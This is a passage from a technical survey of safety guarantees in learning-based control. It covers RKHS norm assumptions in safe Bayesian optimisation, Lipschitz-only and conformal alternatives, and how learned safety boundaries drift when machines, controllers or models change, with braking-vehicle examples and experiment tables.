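A function that changes sharply between nearby settings has a large norm. For example, if the kernel value between two settings is 0.9, the smallest-norm function that equals 1 at both has a norm of 1.03, while the smallest-norm function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of 4.47. The second norm is larger because the function combines bumps of height 10 and −10 that almost cancel out.

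This number has no direct physical meaning, and it changes with the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 for sin(2πx) under three common kernels. A finite set of measurements cannot determine the norm. The simplest function that passes through the measurements never has a larger norm than the true function, and generally has a smaller one. Measurements of 1 at both settings in the example are consistent with a norm of 1.03, but f could rise or fall sharply between them and have a larger norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable upper limit on the norm from what they normally know about a machine.

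### What happens when engineers guess

According to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, most practical applications avoid the problem by setting β to a fixed value such as 2 or 3. This often makes the search cautious, but it generally invalidates the proof. In one application they reviewed, the researchers reported safety violations because the kernel's settings were wrong.

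Fiedler and colleagues measured the effects of guessing β. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, so the correct β was always at least 10. They first checked the band alone, using 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. With β = 2, the true function left the band at one or more points in 27% of the sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions.

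They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions, with 20 measurements per run. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and supplied a valid Lipschitz constant. With β = 2, an average of 3.95% of runs broke the safety limit, and on the worst function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs did. With the correct formula, the true norm and δ set to 1%, no run on any function broke the limit. With the same formula but a norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs on the worst function broke it, although a valid bound would have allowed about 100.

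The table gives the results for all 100 functions. Final performance is 0% if the best setting found is only at the safety limit and 100% if it is the true optimum.

| Method | Runs that broke the limit | Worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| True norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
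| Norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The perfect record with the true norm shows that the theory works when its assumptions hold. Fiedler and colleagues built the functions themselves from a kernel, so they knew the norm, and they used the same kernel to model the functions. Engineers tuning a real machine don't know the norm or which kernel matches the function they are modelling.

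Setting a very high norm as a precaution can stop SafeOpt from testing new speeds. Suppose the model predicts that a stop from 8 m/s leaves 5.6 m, with σ = 0.28 m. If β is 2, the lower bound is 5.04 m and SafeOpt can add speeds up to 9.68 m/s. If β is 10, the lower bound is 2.8 m and it can add speeds only up to 8.93 m/s. If β is 20, the lower bound is zero and it cannot add any speed above 8 m/s, even though it has found no danger. Even with the correct norm, 30% of the runs in the table never got started, so users have a strong motive to choose a smaller β.

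### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

Fiedler and colleagues' solution is to leave the Gaussian process out of the safety check. In their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ the safety limit,

where y is the latest measurement, taken at x, and E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short. The true value at x is at least y − E, and f cannot fall faster than L allows, so f(x′) must be at or above the limit. If L and E are right, every setting that LoSBO tests is safe with certainty rather than with high probability. The Gaussian process still chooses what to test next, but a bad model only makes the search less efficient.

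Noise can make a safe setting near the limit look unsafe and trigger a costly emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E in their experiments to prevent these false alarms. LoSBO still gave the best final performance in the table, but they have not proved that it always explores well. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of possible settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters, so they also developed a version of LoSBO without a grid.

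Unlike the norm, L has a physical meaning. For the braking vehicle, the steepest slope is the highest speed divided by the weakest braking. With a top speed of 15 m/s, this gives 3 for brakes that deliver 5 m/s², and 3.75 if they might deliver only 4 m/s². Setting L too low is still dangerous. With L = 1, one stop from 8 m/s would be enough to certify speeds up to 13.6 m/s, but the vehicle needs 18.5 m to stop from that speed.

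In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that engineers usually do not know L or the noise limit either, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They give an example in which each new state is the previous one multiplied by a setting *a*. The state slowly settles if *a* = 0.9999 but grows exponentially if *a* = 1.0001, so a tiny change in *a* has an enormous effect. Fiedler and colleagues also reject estimating L from tests on the machine, because those tests would already have to be safe, and in their own experiments they calculated the true slope and added 10%. The method is therefore convincing where physics limits the slope, as with braking, but much less so for a controller setting near the edge of stability.

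### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the Gaussian process bound and estimate the norm instead. After each test, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. If the true norm were one more draw from the same distribution, the chance that it exceeded all 1,000 would be 1 in 1,001. The algorithm discards some of the largest norms and uses the next one, because using the largest would be very cautious. A neural network can raise this estimate but not lower it. With the settings in their experiments, the guarantee is that the estimate is at least as large as the true norm with at least 90% probability, at a confidence level of 99%.

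In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two. In another example, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt broke the safety limit when given a norm of 1, and did not find the best setting within the available tests when given 25. The paper's own algorithm found the best setting safely. It also ran 30 tests on a real pendulum, all of them safe.

But the guarantee assumes that the machine's true function resembles a random draw from the functions the algorithm generates. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody has access to the distribution that true functions come from, so generating the random functions amounts to a prior belief about the true one. They also built their test functions from kernel-shaped bumps, much like the random functions, which made the assumption easier to satisfy. This version replaces an earlier one, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which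 assumed that the average norm of the random functions was at least as large as the true function's norm.

Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the norm by extrapolation. As measurements become denser, the norm of the simplest function through them rises towards the true norm, at a rate that theory predicts for certain kernels. Their algorithms fit a curve to this rise and extend it. The estimates were very accurate on functions with known norms. However, for one of the 16 cases with a known finite norm, their table lists an estimated upper bound of 4.49873, slightly below the true value of 4.49880, so the method does not guarantee an upper bound. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that using a finite number of points makes the algorithms partly heuristic.

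Their method also needs exact measurements across the whole range, including settings that might be unsafe. They used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. Taking that many measurements is feasible when engineers want to approximate a controller they can already compute, but not when each point is a test on a machine that could break. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) deals with different kinds of measurement noise but still assumes that the norm is known.

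Engineers can avoid the norm if they accept some unsafe tests. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust the band after each result so that the share of unsafe settings tried does not exceed a chosen rate. When the feedback on safety is exact, this guarantee holds for any function. A rate of 10% would allow five unsafe settings in 50 tests, which may be acceptable if an unsafe test only wastes a sample but not if it destroys the machine.

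### Split conformal prediction and sampling checks

Split conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a learned boundary without knowing the norm or the slope. It treats the trained model as a black box and measures its errors on cases kept out of training.

Suppose a neural network predicts stopping distances, and engineers have 99 test stops that they did not use to train it. For each stop, they calculate how much further the vehicle travelled than the network predicted. They then add the 95th smallest of these errors, say 0.8 m, to every prediction. If the next stop comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being at most 0.8 m.

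The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 stops the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives less protection. A stricter guarantee specifies both the share of cases that may violate the bound and the confidence that the true share is no higher. If the margin is the largest error among N cases, the chance that more than a share ε of new cases will exceed it is at most (1 − ε)^N. For a share of 1% and 95% confidence, N must be at least 299.

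The same calculation applies when engineers check a learned safe set directly. They pick states at random from those the boundary treats as safe and simulate the system from each one with the safety filter running. If none of 299 simulations ends in failure, they can be 95% confident that permissive errors make up less than 1% of the states they sampled from.

*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) applies conformal prediction to neural barrier functions trained on expert demonstrations. The method calculates separate margins for states labelled safe, states labelled unsafe, and states where the barrier condition must hold. If held-out states show violations, it retrains the network with larger margins and checks it again. The final check must use states that played no part in any round of training, because otherwise the network may have been fitted to the test cases.

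All these results require future cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If all 99 stops were on dry road, a margin of 0.8 m is of little use on ice. Dietterich warns in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) that errors can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly in a region that the training data covered poorly.

The guarantees also depend on how engineers choose the calibration states. MS and colleagues sampled more densely near the boundary, so their percentages apply to that sample, not to the states a vehicle encounters in a day's driving. A controller that makes ten decisions a second passes through 600 states a minute. If 1% of the sampled states are bad, the vehicle might encounter several of them every minute or none for a year, depending on its route. The safety filter also affects which states occur, so calibration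 data from runs without the filter may not represent runs with it.

### How long it takes to show that failures are rare

Sampling becomes very expensive when the acceptable failure rate is low. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

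e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

For a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, T is about three million hours. One machine would have to run for about 340 years, or 1,000 machines for about four months, without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 million hours. Safety integrity levels in industrial standards use failure rates of this kind. For a lorry on a motorway, Dietterich gives an acceptable risk of death of one in 100 million hours, which would take about 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate.

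Simulation can produce test hours faster, but the result then applies to the simulator. Formal verification of a neural network can cover every state in a region instead of a sample, but a proof about the vehicle still depends on the model of how the vehicle moves.

The calculation also assumes that the machines and the boundary stay the same during the test. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night collects about 730,000 hours a month. If the operator updates the boundary every month and each version starts a new count, engineers can conclude from a month without failures only that the failure rate is below about four per million hours. No version would stay in service long enough to reach the target. Engineers could count hours from earlier versions only if they had separate evidence that the updates did not increase the risk.

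### What a change in the plant or an update removes

SafeOpt's safe set can grow but never shrink. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves this property, which was meant to be reassuring. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so later measurements can raise the lower bound on f but not reduce it. This is reasonable if f stays the same.

Suppose the brakes wear until they deliver only 4 m/s². The distance left becomes 12 − v²/8, and the highest safe speed falls from 10.95 to 9.80 m/s. SafeOpt would still treat 10.86 m/s as safe, although the vehicle now needs 14.7 m to stop from that speed. LoSBO has the same weakness because it also keeps every setting it has added. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) notes that SafeOpt and its main variants all assume that a safe decision remains safe.

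Researchers can make the model account for time. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) compared such a method with SafeOpt on a changing function. The new method's safe sets stayed within the truly safe region, while SafeOpt's contained several violations. But a kernel that includes time requires an assumption about how quickly the machine changes. Stenger and colleagues describe deleting old data instead, either regularly or when the software detects a change. The search then has to restart from a setting already known to be safe under the new conditions.

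The table shows what each guarantee loses.

| Guarantee | If the plant changes | If engineers update the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process bound with a known norm | Old measurements describe a different function, and its norm may be above the limit | New data are allowed, but a new kernel needs a new limit on the norm |
| Gaussian process bound with an estimated norm | The estimate mixes data from the old and new machine | New data are allowed, but a new kernel needs new random functions and a new estimate |
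| Lipschitz-only method | Old measurements no longer limit f, and L may be too low | Settings added by the same rule remain safe, but a new L needs its own justification |
| Split conformal margin | Calibration cases no longer represent future ones | The old errors belong to the old model, so engineers must calculate new ones on cases kept out of the update |
| Failure-free hours | The failure rate may have changed, so the old hours no longer count | The count starts again |

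Engineers know when they update a boundary, so they can repeat the check before putting the new version into service. Wear is harder to handle because it has no starting date, and the Gaussian process may not reveal it. If the engineers keep testing stops at the same speeds, σ continues to fall as the brakes get worse, because it depends on the number of tests and their speeds but not on their results. Adaptive conformal filtering widens the margin after errors, but it limits only the long-run error rate and does not guarantee that the next action is safe.

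## Experiments on learned boundaries when conditions change

A learned boundary can drift away from the true one in three ways:

- The plant changes while the boundary stays where it was, as when brakes wear.
- An update on new data moves the boundary and makes it wrong for some states that it used to classify correctly.
- The controller or the safety filter changes how the machine behaves. The machine then visits states that the training data did not cover, or produces one-sided data for the next update.

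Records from fusion devices and power grids show real drift, which may have several of these causes at once. In experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time.

### When the plant changes and the boundary does not

Suppose engineers trained the boundary using data from when the vehicle's brakes could slow it at 5 m/s². If the vehicle approaches a wall at 10 m/s, the filter starts full braking 10 m away. The brakes have since worn and now provide only 4 m/s², so the vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop. Over 10 m of braking, v² falls by 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, from 100 to 20, so the vehicle hits the wall at √20, or about 4.5 m/s.

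In general, if the brakes deliver a deceleration of a′ instead of a, a vehicle that starts braking exactly at the old boundary hits the wall at v√(1 − a′/a). If the brakes lose a fifth of their strength, the vehicle hits the wall at 45% of its original speed. If they lose only 1%, it still hits at 10%, or 1 m/s in this example, so even slight wear causes a collision when the boundary has no margin.

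This calculation does not depend on learning, and the formula d ≥ v²/(2a) fails in the same way if nobody updates the value of *a*. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learned model makes the problem worse. They simulated drones with a safety filter that used a learned model to predict the effect of each command. When they made the drone 5% heavier without changing the filter, it broke its altitude limit in every flight on both three-dimensional tasks. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator's own equations for the original drone, which had prediction errors 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier drone still broke the limit in every flight. Its motors could vary their thrust by only 10% either side of what hovering required, so the extra weight used up half of their reserve.

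The learned model did worse than the equations in one test, where a 5% lighter drone had to hold its position. The drone broke a protected limit in 26% of flights with the learned model and 4% with the equations.

Some adaptive filters start with a range of possible values for an unknown quantity and narrow it as measurements arrive, so that they don't always have to be as cautious as a worst-case limit requires. *LBA-CBF* (2026) points out that this range does not widen again if the machine later changes. SafeOpt's growing safe set has the same weakness. The paper's method keeps several candidate models and compares how well each has predicted the last few moments. For the vehicle, there might be one model each for brakes that deliver 5, 4 and 2 m/s². The comparison can only tell these models apart if the vehicle has braked in those moments, because a coasting vehicle moves the same way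 whatever the state of its brakes.

### A threshold that adapts to prediction errors

Another remedy is to leave the learned boundary unchanged and adjust how far the filter keeps the machine from it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi). Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the margin as errors occur, so unlike split conformal prediction, it doesn't require future cases to resemble the calibration cases.

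The filter uses a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which estimates from camera images how safe the machine will be after a proposed action. An ordinary filter of this kind hands control to a learned fallback whenever the estimate is below a fixed threshold. ACoFi adds a margin q to the threshold and adjusts it at every step:

1. When the next image arrives, the software recalculates the value and records how much too high the earlier estimate was.
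2. It counts an error (err = 1) if this overestimate was larger than q, and no error (err = 0) otherwise.
3. It updates a working error rate, αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − err), where α is the error rate that the engineers accept and λ sets the speed of adjustment.
4. It resets q so that a share of roughly 1 − αₜ₊₁ of all the recorded overestimates are no larger than q.

Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in their first task. With these values, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each step without an error raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. After a long enough run of errors, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

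The first task used a simulated car that moved at constant speed and could only steer left, steer right or go straight. It had to reach a goal five times without hitting either of two obstacles, which its main controller ignored. Huriot and colleagues trained the value function on exact speed and steering. In the tests, they varied the speed at random between zero and twice its normal value at every step, added a random steering error as large as a full steering command, or did both. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps.

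| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached the goal all five times in every run, so the adaptive threshold did not reduce task completion. The fallback controlled the car for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 with the fixed threshold.

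The second task, CarGoal, was harder. In each 1,000-step run, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals among fixed hazards and movable cubes, using only camera images. Huriot and colleagues added no disturbance, but they had trained the value function on drives by the unfiltered controller, so the filter itself took the car into unfamiliar states.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
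| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

With the strictest adaptive setting, the car took one-seventh as many unsafe steps as with the fixed threshold and reached 31% fewer goals. Most of the loss in task completion came from using a filter, since the car already reached about 80% fewer goals with the fixed threshold than without a filter.

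ACoFi's guarantee covers the average error rate over a long run, not each step. If αₜ starts at 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the theorem puts the error rate over the first T steps within 17/T of 0.2. Over 600 steps, the rate must be between about 17% and 23%. Over the first 20 steps, the upper limit is above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The errors may also all occur close together, for example on the final approach to a wall.

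A further problem is that both tables count a step as unsafe when the learned value falls below the limit, whether or not the car is near a collision. Suppose the vehicle with worn brakes is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s. A function trained on the old brakes gives a margin of 2 m. After the vehicle coasts for 1 m, the function gives 1 m, as predicted, so ACoFi records no error, although the true margin has gone from −0.5 m to −1.5 m. The mistake appears only when the vehicle brakes hard and the margin shrinks faster than predicted. Huriot and colleagues argue that errors in the learned value can be assumed to accompany changes in true safety. They could have checked this in a simulator, but they do not report how many times a car hit an obstacle.

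The disturbances in the first task were also random variations around the training values. Neither task included a lasting change like brake wear, which weakens braking at every stop.

### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A value function that works from camera images usually depends on a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers change after each action. A safety filter based on the latent state, called a latent safety filter, can have a wrong boundary wherever the world model's predictions are wrong.

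In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that had never driven into a forbidden zone. When they used the model to predict a drive into the zone, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A safety filter trained on such predictions would treat the zone as harmless.

UNISafe trains several predictors on the same recordings and measures how much they disagree about the result of an action. It uses held-out recordings to determine how much disagreement is normal, adds anything above that level to the failure set, and then calculates the safe set as usual. The filter therefore also keeps the machine out of states that would inevitably lead to unfamiliar situations.

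Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each method from 1,000 starting positions.

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps the filter changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
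| UNISafe, counting all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often and left more runs unfinished. The version in the last row also treated ordinary randomness in the motion as a reason for caution. It had slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of its runs ended without a result. A 20% failure rate is still far too high for safety-critical use.

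The method also worked on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of commands that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in fewer of these replays with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

UNISafe deals with gaps in the training data, and Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur in operation. Disagreement between the predictors depends on the latent state and the action, not on what happens next. Worn brakes don't change what a vehicle's camera records, so predictors trained on new brakes would agree with one another and all be wrong. Huriot and colleagues object instead that UNISafe can keep a machine out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

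### When an update moves the boundary

Once engineers know that the brakes have worn, they can retrain the boundary. The new boundary may be better on average and still be wrong about a state that the old one classified correctly. Machine learning researchers call this a negative flip. The dangerous case is an unsafe state that the old boundary classified as unsafe and the new one classifies as safe.

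Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured how often updating an image-recognition network turns right answers into wrong ones. They trained a network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then replaced it with a larger network trained on all 1,000. The error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong. The lower error rate implies that about 9.4% went from wrong to right. When the new network was no larger than the old one, the error rate on the original categories rose to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images went from right to wrong.

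To reduce the flips, Ricci and colleagues trained the new network to agree with the old one where the old one had been right, and kept the old categories well separated from the new ones. With the larger network, this lowered the flips to 3.49%. None of the methods they compared eliminated the flips.

For safety boundaries too, a better average score does not show that every old case still passes. These percentages do not carry over, however, because adding 500 categories pushes the existing ones closer together, while a safety boundary has only two categories, safe and unsafe. Some flips may also be unrelated to the new data, since repeated training on the same data can produce different networks.

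*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports no signal that universally predicts which cases an update will cause a large language model to fail. It is therefore safer for engineers to keep every case that an earlier version passed, and rerun them all before each release, than to check only the cases predicted to fail. This detects regressions only in the kept cases.

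Neither of these studies counted how many states changed label when a classifier was retrained, although the experiment would take little effort. The exact safety boundary is known for the car-following problem that Devonport and Arcak used. Researchers could train a classifier on that problem, retrain it on more runs or on runs with weaker brakes, and count the unsafe states whose label changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

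An update can also erase what a network learned earlier. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) studied this in controllers that keep learning as a robot's body or tasks change. One simulated two-legged robot had to stay below about 3.2 m/s while it lost its back or front leg and later regained it, with a change after every million training steps. In another test, a robot arm had to switch between household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally could not both keep the robots within the safety limits and retain what the controllers had learned before a change.

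An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), shows how retaining old skills can conflict with staying safe. A training method that protects old skills by resisting changes to important network weights forgot less than a standard safe-learning method, but it "heavily violates safety". Adding a penalty for violations brought its safety record close to that of the safe-learning method, and it still forgot less.

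Both studies trained controllers rather than boundaries. Coursey and colleagues also treated safety as a limit on average violations and notified the learning software of every change, whereas gradual wear would happen without notice. But a boundary that keeps training on recent data could forget in the same way. For example, after a dry summer of updates, it might lose what it had learned about stopping on ice.

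### Updating during operation

Some filters update while the machine is running, which leaves no time for a person to rerun old cases. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, tested one on a real 38-gram drone. It flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s and kept a safe distance from both. The obstacles and the required distance stayed fixed. The software learned the effect of the wind, and this determined which commands the filter allowed.

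The filter checked commands 100 times a second. Twice a second, the software retrained a neural network that modelled the wind. Ten times a second, it recalculated a bound on the network's error from recent measurements, giving the newest ones the most weight. The filter allowed only commands that would be safe for any error within the bound. When the network predicted badly, the bound grew and the filter restricted the drone more.

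Basing the bound on measured errors rather than the network's own output gives some protection against a bad update. It also helps with the delay between a change and the next retraining, which Pan and colleagues blame for safety violations in an earlier adaptive method. At two updates a second, a model can be half a second old, and a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 5 m in that time. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires limits on how abruptly the motion and the disturbance can change. A sudden gust might exceed those limits.

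*Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) describes a learned barrier function for environments where the unsafe region moves. At each update, the algorithm deletes obsolete examples, adds new ones and corrects any labels that have changed. Apart from rounding errors, the result is the same as retraining from scratch on the current data, so approximation errors from the updates do not accumulate. The method still depends on correct labels. It can add the machine's current state as a safe example once a person or system has confirmed that the state is outside the unsafe region. This confirmation must establish that the state is in the safe set, not only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

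In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) check the error rate before any update. Their software obtains correct labels for a small random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is within the limit, the system continues and may make small corrections. Otherwise it stops making predictions or hands over, then retrains or returns to an earlier version. This nearly eliminated periods of excessive error in tests on medical images, other pictures and artificial data. Labels for a safety boundary would be harder to get. A pathologist can label an image later, but finding out whether a state 11 m from the wall was safe may require a full emergency stop.

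### When the controller or the filter changes the data

In the experiments by Kushwaha and Biron, the clearest measurements of drift came from drones that had not changed. Their filter keeps a margin meant to cover 95% of the learned model's prediction errors. They set the margin using recorded flights by one controller, then trained new controllers. The margin covered 94% to 96% of the errors on fresh flights by the original controller, but as few as 3% on flights by the new ones. In one of the tasks, median coverage with the new controllers was 31%.

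Only about 3% of the variation in the original controller's commands was independent of the drone's state, so the model could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state. In the learned model, one of the four motors pushed the drone the wrong way, but the predictions were still accurate as long as the drone flew as it had in the recordings.

The same could happen with the braking vehicle. If every recorded driver braked at exactly the rate needed to stop at the wall, the recordings would not show what happens when someone brakes later and harder. A new controller that brakes this way would be outside the data, even on the same road with the same brakes.

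Recalculating the margins from the new controllers' flights restored the coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large, and the motors had too little power in reserve to maintain them. Adding much larger random variations to the commands during the original recordings worked better, raising median coverage on the drone tasks to between 88% and 96%. Random variations are easy to add in a simulator, but Kushwaha and Biron note that large ones occasionally made a flight go out of control.

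For two simulated walking and running robots, even these recordings did not produce a good model. Kushwaha and Biron let the margin adapt during training, using the same kind of update as ACoFi, and then froze it. This reduced the share of steps on which the robots broke their speed limits from 31.9% with the original fixed margin to 2.4% for one robot, and from 72.3% to zero for the other. This is stronger evidence for adaptive margins than the ACoFi tests, because the simulator checked each step against the true limit.

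To certify a finished controller, they flew it with its filter in up to 300 fresh episodes for each margin they tried. If no more than eight episodes were unsafe, they could be 95% confident that the true share of unsafe episodes was below 5%. They certified 68 of 80 controllers, and none of the 68 exceeded that 5% limit in a further 200 episodes. The certificate covers one frozen controller and margin, so engineers who train the controller further have to certify it again, even if they leave the boundary unchanged.

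*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) identifies the difference between training and operating conditions as a cause of wrong safety values. To reduce this difference, it trains its value function on data from a mixture of controllers. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) deals with robots whose controller learned from demonstrations and whose safety filter corrects some of its actions. The corrections can take the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where the controller may perform badly and need more correction.

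### A boundary calculated from corrupted measurements

In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) show how a faulty system can move the boundary that is supposed to restrain it. They simulated an F-16 in which the pilot and an automatic assistant both control the pitch. The safety envelope sets a lower and an upper limit on the pilot's workload. They calculate workload from the size of the pilot's commands and how fast those commands change. The lower limit is needed because a pilot with too little work may lose track of what the aircraft is doing.

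Their earlier method calculated these limits from the aircraft's actual state. They tested it with a faulty assistant that gave a wrong command that grew steadily. As the command changed the aircraft's state, the limits moved too, so the filter kept letting the command through.

The new method calculates the limits from a model of the same pilot flying the same aircraft without the assistant. A fault in the assistant cannot affect this model, so the limits were identical in all the tests. The filter also keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. The growing fault made the tracking error 13.8% larger than for the pilot alone, and the new filter reduced this increase to 0.9%. In the worst of the four faults, the error was 76.7% larger without the filter and 13.3% smaller with it. But the filter also removed much of the benefit of a working assistant, which reduced the error by 30.2%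 without the filter and 12.9% with it.

Uzun and Yildiz demonstrated this drift in a simulator, using an envelope that was not learned, and did not measure how often it occurs. But the mechanism applies to any boundary that software recalculates from the machine's own measurements. If the vehicle's speed sensor reads 8 m/s when the true speed is 10 m/s, the calculated stopping distance falls from 10 m to 6.4 m. An accurate independent reference would reveal the fault. Uzun and Yildiz used the same equations for the aircraft and the model, so they did not test what happens when the aircraft itself has changed.

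### Boundaries learned on one machine and used on another

Engineers may want to record skilled operators on one machine and use the learned boundary on another. Using the boundary on a vehicle with worn brakes is similar, because that vehicle is in effect a different machine from the one in the recordings.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that, under ideal conditions, an algorithm that infers a constraint from safe demonstrations learns more than the failure set, such as the position of a tree. It learns all the states from which the demonstrator's machine could no longer avoid the tree. An expert who never hits the tree also never enters one of these states, so the demonstrations look the same whether the expert was avoiding the tree or all of those states.

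In one experiment, an algorithm learned constraints from about 200 demonstrations for each of two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The learned constraints roughly matched each car's exact set of unsafe states, which was larger for the less agile car.

The learned constraint therefore depends on the machine. Suppose the demonstrator's car brakes at 5 m/s², so at 10 m/s the learned boundary is 10 m from a wall. Engineers then use this boundary on a lorry that brakes at 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 m to stop. If the lorry's filter starts braking only at 10 m, the lorry hits the wall at about 7 m/s. If the engineers instead treat the learned constraint as a failure set and calculate a new safe set for the lorry, they get the correct 20 m. Qadri and colleagues warn that such a recalculation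 is often too cautious, though it is exact in this simple case. If the boundary is learned from the lorry and used on the car, the car keeps 20 m away when it needs only 10 m, and recalculating does not help.

Qadri and colleagues derived these effects of transfer mathematically. They did not test a constraint learned on one car in the other and count the collisions, so the size of the problem on real machines is unknown. They suggest collecting demonstrations on several different machines and keeping only the states that are unsafe for all of them, which would approximate the failure set itself more closely.

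Learned boundaries are easier to transfer when engineers know how the machines move. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the equations of motion, the limits on the controls and the demonstrator's objective are known. Its algorithm generates routes that the demonstrator could have taken and that would have scored better on that objective, then infers that each must pass through a forbidden state. It marks only states that it can prove are forbidden, and the result can be used for a second machine with different dynamics. Engineers would still need the correct equations for the second machine to calculate its safe set, and they would not have them if its brakes had worn unnoticed.

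## Learned limits in fusion devices and power grids

For more than two decades, researchers have used data to learn operating limits for experimental fusion devices and electricity grids. Both systems keep changing as physicists replace the wall of a fusion device or try a new type of experiment, and as grid operators switch lines in and out of service. Most of the published results come from replayed records or simulations, and a few come from live operation.

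### How a disruption predictor works

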